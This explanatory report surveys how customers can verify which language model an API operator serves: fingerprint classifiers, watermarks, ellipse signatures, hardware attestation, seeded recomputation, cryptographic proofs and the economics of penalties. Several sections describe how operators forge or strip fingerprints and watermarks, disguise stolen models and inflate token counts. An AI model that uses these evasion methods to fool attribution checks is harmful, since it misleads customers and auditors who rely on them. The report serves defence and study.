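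Similar training raised the Qwen-based rewriter's rate on the original commercial summaries, with the Gemma label included, from 19% to 69%. This training did not use a stand-in classifier that covered Gemma. An extra label therefore helps only until the attacker retrains. The tester could also retrain, by collecting rewritten texts and training a classifier to recognise them, but the study did not test this.

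### What rewriting costs and what it leaves alone

A rewrite that gets the facts wrong is of little use to a customer. Yuan and colleagues used a separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to compare rewritten summaries of 60 news articles with the articles themselves. The model passed 75% of the large rewriter's texts as faithful, but only 37% of the small one's. Multiplying each pass rate by the success rate among the texts that passed gives the share that were both faithful and convincing.

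| Rewriter | Passed the judge | Reached the target, if passed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with five examples | 63% | 38% | 24% |
| Large rewriter | 75% | 53% | 40% |
| Small rewriter | 37% | 71% | 26% |

On this measure, the large rewriter imitates other models better than the small one, which barely beats a method that shows a model five examples. The small rewriter does better when methods are compared at equal automatic scores for factual consistency, where its success rate stayed at about 61%. Nobody checked either measure against human readers.

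The classifiers in the experiment also received only finished summaries, whereas a customer can send any prompt. A rewriter that preserves content would leave many kinds of evidence unchanged, including the random numbers a model picks, the tools it chooses and the maths problems it gets wrong. To change these, the operator would have to change the answers themselves. If the operator's API returned log-probabilities, the operator would also need to supply values that fit the rewritten text.

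### Forged fingerprints in images

Image generators also leave fingerprints, as faint patterns in the pixels. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2026) tested 14 methods that use these patterns to identify which generator made an image. They used pictures of faces from 12 generators and allowed attackers to make only changes too small to see. One attacker had full access to the fingerprinting method. A weaker one could only collect images from the 12 generators and train a stand-in classifier, much as Yuan's attacker did with text.

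Impersonation, which the paper calls forgery, was harder than disguise, which it calls removal. The most accurate detection method, a neural network, identified the right generator 98.5% of the time. An attacker with full access to the network removed the fingerprint every time and forged a chosen one 99.6% of the time. The weaker attacker still removed the fingerprint 78% of the time but forged the chosen one only 6% of the time. If that 78% of images had been spread randomly over the eleven wrong labels, about 7% of all images would have received the target label, so the weaker attacker was no better than chance at forging a chosen fingerprint.

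The weaker attacker's best forgery rate against any method was 25.5%. Text rewriting succeeded much more often, but the two results are hard to compare because Yuan's classifiers had only four labels and the rewriter could change every word.

Yao and Juarez explain the gap geometrically. An attacker can remove a fingerprint by pushing an image over the nearest boundary between labels, but forging one requires moving the image into a particular region, which may be far away. With only two labels the tasks are the same, since an image that leaves one region enters the other. They also found that generators' fingerprints that were easy to remove tended to be hard to forge, perhaps because they sit in isolated regions. Claude's summaries of scientific papers fit the same pattern, since it was easy to rewrite them so that they no longer looked like Claude's but hard to make other text look like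 them.

Yao and Juarez (2025) also designed a defence, which they describe in *SPRINT*. The tester secretly chooses some pixel positions and trains a model for each generator to predict those pixels from the whole image. The tester then attributes an image to the generator whose model predicts best. This method was right 99.17% of the time on 12 generators, and removal and forgery each succeeded about 1% of the time or less. The protection depends on keeping the positions secret, because an attacker who doesn't know them trains its stand-in model on the wrong task. Yao and Juarez did not test an attacker who could submit images to the detector and learn from its answers.

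### Copied watermarks

A developer can also add a recognisable pattern on purpose, in the form of a watermark. In the most common design for text, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the software makes green ones slightly more likely. Suppose a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of T tokens contains G green ones. Someone with the key can calculate

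z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is about 0 for ordinary text. If γ is 25%, a 200-token text should contain about 50 green tokens by chance. If it contains 80, z is 4.9, above the threshold of 4 that many detectors use.

A forger doesn't have the watermark's key, but a model trained on watermarked text learns some of the watermark. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) isolated the pattern that a small model had learned and used it to steer the output of an unwatermarked model. They set the detector to accept 1% of ordinary text as watermarked. On book reports, it accepted 70% of their forgeries of a watermarked Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 75% of the genuine model's texts. Training alone gave 34%. When they imitated the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the detector accepted 99% of the forgeries and 79% of the genuine texts. Forgeries succeeded less often when the forging and imitated models came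 from different families, at 50% for GPT-OSS-20B and 55% for Phi-4.

DITTO also worked against SynthID, Google's watermark, which alters how a model samples tokens. On creative writing, the detector accepted 84% of forgeries and 98% of genuine texts. On book reports, however, it accepted only 13% of the forgeries that imitated the 8-billion-parameter model, barely more than the 9% of unwatermarked texts it accepted by mistake. This result contradicts An and colleagues' conclusion that DITTO has "a universal ability to learn and imitate artificial statistical bias".

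As with fingerprints, success rates fall when the text also has to be good. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested DITTO on the harder task of adding a watermark to an existing text without changing its meaning. Against one green-list watermark, 94.3% of DITTO's texts fooled the detector, but only 56.0% also kept the meaning. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop for an older attack, De-Mark. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of its forgeries, but only 47% to 64% also met a standard for text quality.

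Distortion-free watermarks are harder to copy. They leave the model's word choices unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, so there is less of a pattern to learn. DITTO and two other attacks fooled the detector for one such watermark less than 9% of the time. Huang and colleagues' rewriter fooled it 82.8% of the time, and 62.0% of its texts also kept their meaning. The rewriter needed only 100 pairs of original and watermarked texts because any single key still leaves a pattern.

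### Traces of a forged watermark

A forgery that fools the detector may still differ from genuine watermarked text. The genuine watermarking software has the key and favours green tokens everywhere. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) argues that a forger learns which tokens are green only from the phrases in its training data, so its text should contain more green tokens in common phrases than in rare ones.

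Their test measures the correlation S between how common each phrase is and whether its last token is green. Genuine text can show some correlation too, because a model often has only one sensible way to finish a common phrase, whatever the token's colour. The developer therefore has its own model continue from the opening of the suspect text and calculates the correlation S′ for the result. If both texts have T tokens,

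z = (S − S′) / √(2/T)

and a value far from 0 points to forgery. The table shows how often the test caught forgeries when it wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine texts. The researchers tried two kinds of attack on several versions of the green-list watermark. The last column is a calculation from the formula for a correlation gap of 0.1.

| Tokens | Easiest case | Hardest case | Expected for a gap of 0.1 |
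|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62% | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 37% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 73% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 91% | 90% |

The hardest case behaves almost exactly as a gap of 0.1 would. The trace is faint but consistent, so detection depends mainly on collecting enough text. The developer would often miss a single forged news article of 500 tokens, but would probably detect someone who publishes many, because it can join texts from the same source and test them together.

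The test appeared before DITTO, so these figures do not cover it. DITTO gives more weight to phrases that are common in its training data, an imbalance of the kind the test is designed to detect, so it may well leave the same trace. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger could avoid this by also learning the colours of rare phrases. Only the holder of the key can run the test, so it can help a developer accused of writing something it did not write, but not a customer who wants to know which model is answering.

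## Signatures and proofs that are hard to forge

Fine-tuned impersonators and rewriters only have to produce convincing text. Impersonation is harder when the operator must also return token probabilities, because these follow a geometric pattern fixed by the model's last layers. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) explains how to check this pattern and what it would take to copy it.

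### The ellipse in a model's outputs

Just before a model scores its vocabulary, it holds a summary of the text so far as a list x of d numbers. For Llama 3 8B, d is 4,096. Nearly all current models then normalise this list, which in simplified form means

x̂ = x / √(x₁² + … + x_d²)

Every x̂ has length 1, so it lies on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. The final layer turns it into the raw token scores:

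ℓ = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

Here W, γ and β are weights learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The formula stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere in the same way for every prompt. A stretched sphere is an ellipse (strictly, a hyperellipsoid), so all of a model's scores lie on one ellipse. Another model has different final weights, so it has a different ellipse.

APIs that expose any token scores return log-probabilities instead of raw scores. For a given prompt, every token's log-probability differs from its raw score by the same constant. Subtracting each list's average from its entries therefore gives the same numbers, which also lie on an ellipse.

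Suppose a tiny model has d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and its scores are always (2a, b, −2a, −b), where (a, b) is a point on a circle of radius 1. A verifier who receives (1.2, 0.8, −1.2, −0.8) undoes the final layer and gets (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, so the output passes. The output (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (0.5, 1), which has length 1.12, so it fails.

The failed output still gets part of the pattern right, because its last two scores are the negatives of its first two, as in every genuine output. Rules of this kind form a linear signature, which researchers had already used to identify models. A forger can easily copy these rules by working them out from about d genuine outputs, then adjusting its own model's scores to obey them.

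To test the ellipse signature, Finlayson and colleagues took outputs from four open-weight models (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss), gave each model's outputs the linear signatures of the others, and measured how far they fell from each model's ellipse. The outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

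### What a forger would have to pay

The only known way to produce new points on an unknown ellipse is to find the ellipse first. Its equation has the form

Σ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ + Σ Pᵢ xᵢ = 1

where the first sum runs over pairs with i ≤ j. There are d(d+1)/2 coefficients Q and d coefficients P, which makes d(d+3)/2 unknowns. Each genuine output supplies one equation. For the tiny model above, the forger needs five outputs, because five points fix an ellipse in a plane. At d = 512 it needs 131,840, and at d = 4,096 it needs 8,394,752. With fewer, many different ellipses fit the data, and the forger can't tell which new points are safe.

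Each output also takes many queries, because the forger needs d log-probabilities and an API returns only a few at a time. Prompts also have to get longer once the forger has used every one-token prompt. The total cost therefore grows as d³ log d. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, a small model with d = 1,536, and over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a model the size of Llama 3 70B, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate over $16 million.

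The forger must then solve for about d² unknowns, which takes time proportional to d⁶. The researchers recovered the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and d = 64, so the attack works on a small scale. They timed the fitting on 64 processors for ellipses of up to 256 dimensions and estimated by extrapolation that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. They offer that figure only for intuition, because going from 256 to 8,192 dimensions multiplies the measured time by about a billion.

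This is weaker protection than cryptography normally provides. The computation needed to break a good cryptographic scheme grows exponentially with the length of the key, while the computation needed to find an ellipse grows only as a power of d. Nobody has proved that a forger needs to find the whole ellipse, and a faster method may exist.

### Where the ellipse is useful

The biggest practical obstacle is getting enough log-probabilities. A full check needs at least d of them for a single token, which means thousands for a large model, but none of the eleven API services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned more than 20. Users of some services could recover the rest by adjusting a setting that makes chosen tokens more likely, but several major providers removed or restricted that setting after researchers used it to reconstruct full outputs. With fewer than d values,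 a verifier can check an output only against a projection of the ellipse. It can reject an output that falls outside the projection but can't confirm one that falls inside.

The verifier must also know W, γ and β, and anyone who knows them can forge the signature by picking a point on the sphere and applying the formula. Open-weight models therefore get no protection. The developer of a closed model would have to share these weights with someone it trusts to keep them secret. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that requires developers to give their ellipses to a third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the developer denied producing it, the third party could check the log-probabilities.

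A valid signature on each token doesn't prove that the whole reply is genuine. An impersonator could record many real outputs and string together those whose most likely tokens spell out the text it wants. The verifier could check for reused outputs in a database of all the model's past outputs, though keeping one would be expensive. The verifier could also use software that can often reconstruct the preceding text from log-probabilities, since a spliced reply would give inconsistent reconstructions.

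Someone who has stolen the weights can erase the ellipse signature by slightly changing the final layer or the outputs, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a model wasn't copied. The signature also can't reliably detect tampering, because it depends only on the last layers and a change elsewhere can leave it intact. Finlayson and colleagues expect most quantised copies to keep it, since operators usually leave the final layer at full precision. The signature is suited to authentication, where a model's owner wants others to recognise the model's outputs.

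An owner willing to change its software could attach an ordinary cryptographic signature to each reply. This would give much stronger protection against forgery by outsiders, such as a reseller passing off another model's text as the developer's. It wouldn't help a customer who suspects the developer itself because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

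### Attestation by hardware

Cai and colleagues suggest placing that trust in the chip instead. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the hardware loads software into it, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The software can hash the model's weights in the same way. The hardware then signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing an attestation, and the user compares the hashes with published ones. The user's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area, or the operator could show one machine's attestation and answer from another machine.

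The signature covers the program and the weights, so inference noise doesn't affect it, even though the replies can vary from run to run.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs also needs a trusted environment on the machine's main processor, so a user may have to trust two manufacturers. Nvidia's H100 encrypts data moving between the GPU and that processor, but it leaves the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The later B100 encrypts both.

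Confidential computing slows a busy service only slightly. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an H100, the protection cut throughput by 15% with one request at a time but by less than 3% with 64 at once. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200. With standard software settings, the loss rose to between 30% and 40%, but they consider this larger loss avoidable. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

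Users still have to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and assume that nobody can extract secrets from the chip through side effects such as timing. Outsiders also learn little from a hash unless they can inspect the software it identifies. In Anthropic's design for confidential inference, a key server decides which environments to trust, so users ultimately have to trust whoever runs that server. The company is exploring ways for other parties to validate the code and run their own servers.

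### Checking by recomputation

A tester who has the model's weights can rerun the computation instead of trusting a chip, but has to allow for inference noise. In the later conference version of their paper, Cai and colleagues concluded that this noise keeps log-probability checks from working in production.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduce the problem by fixing the random choices. Many services pick a token by adding a random number gᵢ to each raw score:

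zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

T is the temperature, and the token with the highest zᵢ wins. A computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the verifier has the same seed, it can recreate them and work out which token the service should have picked. The test measures how far the actual token t fell short:

δ = maxᵢ zᵢ − zₜ

Suppose the raw scores are 2.0 for "Yes", 1.5 for "Sure" and 0.2 for "No", the temperature is 1, and the seed gives 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.1, so the service should answer "Sure". A rounding error of 0.01 would not change the answer. If the service answers "Yes", δ is 0.3.

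In experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test distinguished 4-bit copies from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was harder to detect when honest services used different GPUs, because the tolerance then had to cover the differences between chips.

A shared seed makes imitation much harder. In the earlier example, Birch's and an impersonator's answers to one question have a total variation distance of 0.05. A tester who only counts answers needs at least about 600 of them to keep both error rates at 1%. With a shared seed, the two models must disagree on at least 5% of answers. If Birch always gave the same answer for the same seed, 90 answers would reveal a mismatch 99% of the time. Noise raises that number. The operator must not choose the seed, because it could search for one that makes its substitute's answers match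 Birch's.

Other methods compare the model's internal activations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the service sends a compressed record of these activations, and the verifier checks it by running the model on the same text. Karvonen and colleagues' own activation test needed only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy of the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) avoids a full rerun. It reports that the extra work, relative to a normal pass through the model, is 0.97% for the operator and 0.12% for the verifier.

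Matching activations don't prove that the model wrote the text, however. An operator could write a reply with a cheap model and then run the expensive one over it to get the right activations. This could save money, because reading a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. A seeded check would catch it, because the cheap model's words would often differ from those the expensive model would generate with the same seed.

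### Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't need the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights W. For a prompt x and a seed r, it then proves that its reply y satisfies

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's computation. If the proof reveals nothing else, it is a zero-knowledge proof, and a developer can use it without exposing a closed model. It doesn't hide the user's prompt from the operator, as *NanoZK* (2026) notes.

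Until recently, these proofs were far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. Pal, Zahran and colleagues still called such proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026).

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove that an output came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 on one H100, or about 110 tokens a second. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a second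 system the same month.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick (17 billion parameters active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPU time, compared with plain inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |
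| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checked by default | One token | Every token, the sampling and the stopping point |
| Top token differs from the 16-bit model's | 6.8% to 9.4% of positions | 13.7% of positions |

The GPU times are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style service on eight H100s, while Sable's is Solberg's own software for running the model. The figures for what FlashProve checks and how often its tokens differ also come from Solberg, who built the competing system. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token, but by a looser standard. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models.

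Both systems deal with noise by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on any chip and in any order, so the proof can be exact. The replacement is a slightly different model, which explains the last row of the table. The effect on ability seems small. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K.

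Song objects that commercial services don't run this version. An honest operator that serves the usual model would sometimes give a reply that has no proof. FlashProve-Next instead lets the operator serve the usual model, record its intermediate results and prove randomly chosen pieces of the computation. Each piece starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't accumulate and the permitted error can stay small.

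If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ at 50% and k at 105, this probability is so small that an operator could make 2⁶⁴ attempts and still almost certainly fail. But an operator that skips slightly less than half of the work, or replaces slightly less than half of the tokens, can pass every time. Lowering σ to 10% requires 691 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. The method is also far from commercial scale, and even at a lower security setting, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

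A proof can identify a model only if the commitment it relies on is known to match that model's weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) warns that a proof over hidden weights may show only that some set of weights fits, not that those weights belong to the advertised model. For an open-weight model, anyone can check Sable's commitment by recomputing it from the published weights. For a closed model, an evaluator could test the model behind a particular commitment, and customers could then check that their proofs use the same commitment.

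Users also have to trust the checking software. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all agree (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). An error in the program that creates proofs could leak the model's weights, but it couldn't make a sound checker accept a false proof.

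Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, or about $16 per million tokens. Customers could reduce the total cost by requesting proofs for a random 1% of replies after receiving them. An operator that substituted another model in one reply out of ten would then fail a check about once every 1,000 replies, and customers would have a more than 99% chance of catching it within 5,000 replies. Proofs would raise the operator's computing bill by roughly half, whereas proving every reply would multiply it by more than 40.

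### Who has to cooperate, and why they might

All of these schemes ask more of an operator than an ordinary identity test, which needs only its replies.

| Scheme | The operator has to | The checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse signature | Return thousands of log-probabilities per token | The secret weights of the last layers |
| Hardware attestation | Use supported chips and software that others can inspect | Published hashes and the manufacturer's public key |
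| Recomputation with a seed | Use an agreed seed and disclose any hidden prompt | The full weights |
| Cryptographic proof | Commit to the weights and create proofs | The commitment and the proof |

Recomputation works best for open-weight models. Testers can already use it on them without an agreed seed by setting the temperature to zero. A customer of a closed model would have to rely on the developer or an auditor to do it.

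The proof can come from someone other than the party under suspicion. If a developer attaches a proof to each reply, a reseller can pass it along but can't create one for a reply from a cheaper model. This protects the developer's reputation, and the customer doesn't need to trust anyone in between.

Developers have reasons to want such checks on their own systems. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists protection against insiders and against tampering with a deployed model. It adds that auditors could confirm they evaluated the model in use. Recomputation can also catch mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the company's service from choosing the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies.

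If a statistical test wrongly flags an honest operator, the operator could use an attestation or a proof to show that the test was wrong. A seller of a cheap substitute would decline to provide one. For now, customers can infer little from a refusal, because most honest operators don't offer proofs either.

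## What an operator gains and loses by being flagged

Few operators offer attestations or proofs, so most customers must rely on statistical tests, which a determined seller can sometimes pass with the wrong model. A seller considering a cheaper model must weigh the savings against the risk of being flagged. How accurate the test needs to be depends on how much that seller would lose if flagged.

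### When substitution pays

Let G be the seller's gain if its substitute passes, F its loss if a test flags it, and C the cost of making the substitute imitate the advertised model. The seller pays C either way. If the test catches the substitute with probability p, the expected profit from cheating is

(1 − p)G − pF − C

This is above zero when

p < (G − C) / (G + F)

Suppose the gain is 100 and the imitation costs 5. A company that would lose 400 in cancelled contracts profits from cheating only if p, the chance of being flagged, is below 0.19. A company that would lose 50 profits as long as p is below 0.63. The best of Zhang, Li and Wang's Gemma impersonators failed the writing-habits classifier 41% of the time, which would deter the first company but not the second.

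The amounts should all cover the same period, such as a year, and p is the chance of at least one detection in that time. Customers can therefore raise p by repeating a weak test. If each run independently has a 5% chance of detecting the substitute, five runs have a 23% chance of detecting it at least once, which is enough to deter the first company. Twenty runs have a 64% chance, which is enough to deter the second.

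A seller could also save C by running the cheap model as it is. If imitation lowers the chance of detection from p₀ to p₁, it is worth the cost when

(p₀ − p₁)(G + F) > C

The company with 400 at stake would recover the cost if imitation lowered the chance of detection by just over one percentage point. The other company would need a reduction of more than three points. So among sellers who do cheat, those with the most to lose have the most reason to pay for a good imitation.

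### Penalties and false alarms

If a larger F deters more sellers, very large penalties might seem to make up for a weak test. But tests also flag honest sellers. Let a be the false-alarm rate, and suppose that a false alarm costs an honest seller the same F. Honesty then has an expected cost of aF, and cheating stops paying only when

F ≥ ((1 − p)G − C) / (p − a)

The table uses the same gain of 100 and imitation cost of 5.

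| Chance of catching a substitute | False-alarm rate | Smallest penalty that deters | Expected cost to an honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 850 | 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 1,700 | 85 |
| 30% | 5% | 260 | 13 |
| 80% | 5% | 20 | 1 |

In the second row, an honest seller that earns less than 85 over the period would be better off leaving the market. A more accurate test helps honest sellers because it allows a lower penalty and raises fewer false alarms for each cheat it catches.

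Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, derives a similar condition for networks in which independent owners rent out hardware and software automatically fines anyone who fails an audit. Qazi works for Volt Capital, an investor. In this model, the penalty must be at least

Γ = max (Δ / ε)

where Δ is the gain from a particular way of cheating and ε is how much it raises the chance of failing the audit. The formula takes the largest value because an audit that only reports pass or fail can't adjust the penalty to the offence. The penalty has to be large enough for the most tempting and least detectable kind of cheating, in the circumstances where the temptation is greatest.

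No penalty can deter a profitable form of cheating that doesn't raise the chance of failing the test. Compressing a model to 8 bits is nearly such a case. The rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues flagged an 8-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B about as rarely as it is meant to flag honest services. A customer who relied on that test could threaten any penalty without giving the seller a reason to run the full model.

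Qazi also notes that heavy penalties can push honest providers to spend money only to lower their chance of failing. An honest seller of language models might, for example, delay moving to faster chips because the change could affect its models' outputs enough to trigger an alarm.

Customers can protect honest sellers by acting only after two failed tests. If the tests are independent, the detection rate in the third row becomes 9% and the false-alarm rate 0.25%. An honest seller's expected penalty falls from 13 to about 2.5, although the penalty itself has to rise from 260 to about 980 to remain a deterrent. Retesting helps much less when the false alarm has a lasting cause, such as an unusual chip, because the second test will probably fail for the same reason.

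Another approach is to reduce the gain from cheating. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies operators who run the right model but bill for more tokens than it generated. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the operator can report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer receives the same text, so no test of the text can reveal the fraud. The paper presents a way to produce longer splits that still look plausible, and running it cost less than the extra revenue it brought in.

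They proved that, if a reply's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, the only way to remove this incentive is to price tokens in proportion to their length in characters. A seller who charges by the character could still profit from using a cheaper model, because the price of a reply would stay the same while its cost fell.

### Paying for the second-best service

A customer who can judge the quality of replies may not need to identify the model. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who divides T queries among K providers. Each provider publishes a price per token but can secretly run a cheaper model or exaggerate the length of its replies. The customer scores each reply and subtracts what it cost. Providers know the customer's rules from the start and try to maximise their profit, which is defined as zero for an honest provider.

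The customer first sends each provider a trial batch of queries, then gives most of the remaining work to the one with the best average value. The customer tells this provider the second-best provider's average value, and drops the chosen provider if its average falls noticeably below that level.

At the end, the customer sends every provider some queries without checking the replies. Providers can answer these as cheaply as they like and bill for the maximum length, so the queries act as a bonus. Part of the bonus depends on each provider's performance in the trial, which gives providers a reason to be honest during it. The best provider loses another part if the customer has had to drop it.

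Suppose three providers, if they were honest, would each be worth 10, 8 and 5 cents per query to the customer, after the customer pays for the replies. The first wins most of the work but only has to deliver 8 cents of value. It can profit from the 2-cent difference by running a cheaper model or padding its bill.

The researchers proved that, if every provider follows the strategy that the rules encourage, the customer's total value is at least

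u − O(T^(1−ε) log T + T^(2ε))

Here u is what the second-best provider would deliver over all T queries if it were honest, and ε is a number between 0 and ½ that the customer chooses. The shortfall grows more slowly than T, so the loss per query shrinks towards zero. Choosing ε = ⅓ makes both terms grow at the same rate, roughly T^(2/3).

No provider can gain much by departing from its strategy, whatever the others do. Cao and colleagues also proved that no rules with this property can guarantee the customer any fixed share of the difference between the best and second-best providers. In the example, the customer couldn't count on even 8.2 cents. Intuitively, if a provider expected the customer to hold it to its trial performance, it would have a reason to do worse in the trial.

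The guarantee depends on several assumptions. A provider's more expensive models must always serve the customer better, and their extra value must at least equal their extra cost. The providers must also know in advance how well the models perform, and they must not collude. If the second provider in the example agreed to perform at only 5 cents during the trial, the first could lower its service to match, and the two could share the proceeds.

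The researchers tested the rules in a simulation with three providers, each of which could choose among three models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The million simulated queries asked for the maximum flow through a network, a task that software can score automatically. The provider with the strongest model earned the most on average, over 216 combinations of strategies, by following the strategy recommended in the proof. With these settings, the trial takes about 4,000 queries per provider. The researchers suggest the method for large business customers and platforms that aggregate many providers.

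The method lets the winning provider substitute a cheaper model as long as the replies are good enough. That may suit a company that wants its problems solved, but not a hospital that has approved one particular model or a researcher who is publishing results about it.

### Ownership reverses the incentive

In an ownership test, a match is bad for the operator. Suppose a company trained its model independently, so that the test would match it to the protected model only with the false-match rate a. If the company pays C to imitate the protected model and this raises the chance of a match to q, its expected result changes by

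−C − (q − a)F

Both terms are negative. If altering its outputs costs 5, the penalty is 400 and the chance of a match rises from 1% to 60%, the company would be worse off by 241. Unless a match brings some other benefit, the company should not alter its outputs.

An operator with a derived model that it has no right to use has the opposite problem. If it pays D for a disguise that lowers the chance of a match from p₀ to p₁, the disguise is worth buying when

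(p₀ − p₁)(G + F) > D

This has the same form as the condition for buying an imitation, except that the operator is paying to make its outputs less like the protected model's. If the gain is 100, the penalty is 400, and the disguise lowers the chance of a match from 90% to 20%, the disguise is worth up to 350 to the operator.

An operator that copies a model saves roughly the cost of the training it avoids. In *IPGuard*, a paper on image classifiers, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) expect an arms race between owners and thieves that may last until stealing a model and evading the test costs more than training one from scratch. They treat a match as a first step, after which the owner can look for further evidence and sue.

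Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that a thief who holds the weights can defeat ten recent ownership schemes, most of them completely, while keeping the model useful. They assume that the thief can't run a different model of the same quality. A thief who could would be able to use that model to answer every query, or at least to rephrase every reply from the stolen one, but would have had little reason to steal.

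This assumption fits the economics well at the time of the theft. It weakens as rivals catch up, because the thief may later be able to download an equally good model and switch to it. The assumption explains why Nasery and colleagues measure the quality of the disguised model as well as how often it escapes detection, since stealing a model is no longer worthwhile if the disguise ruins its replies.

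### What a match cost the Llama3-V team

The makers of Llama3-V, a model that processes both images and text, withdrew it within about a week of launch, without any court case. In the Hugging Face discussion *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, a user named pzc163 publicly accused the team of copying the structure and code of MiniCPM, a Chinese model, and merely renaming the variables. OpenBMB, the group that publishes MiniCPM, investigated and found that the Llama3-V weights ran correctly with MiniCPM's code after the parameters were renamed. It posted its findings in the same discussion.

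The most striking evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips. OpenBMB had trained MiniCPM to do this but had never announced it, and the training used images that OpenBMB had labelled and not yet released. On 1,000 such images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time, while other pairs of models based on Llama 3 never agreed. MiniCPM made 236 mistakes and Llama3-V made 194, with 182 in common. If the mistakes had been independent, about 46 would have overlapped. Some images are harder than others, which would raise that number, but independent training could hardly explain how Llama3-V could read the characters at all.

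Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that the developers admitted their model was "very similar" to the Chinese one. Two of them apologised publicly and said they would withdraw it, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). They had released the model under their own names and had academic reputations to protect. Someone who had uploaded the same weights anonymously would have lost much less.

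### Penalties for distillation

An operator whose model is only distilled from the protected one should pass an ownership test, but its model may still write much like the original. This resemblance is usually a side effect of acquiring the original's abilities cheaply, and it could become a liability if developers or governments punish distillation itself.

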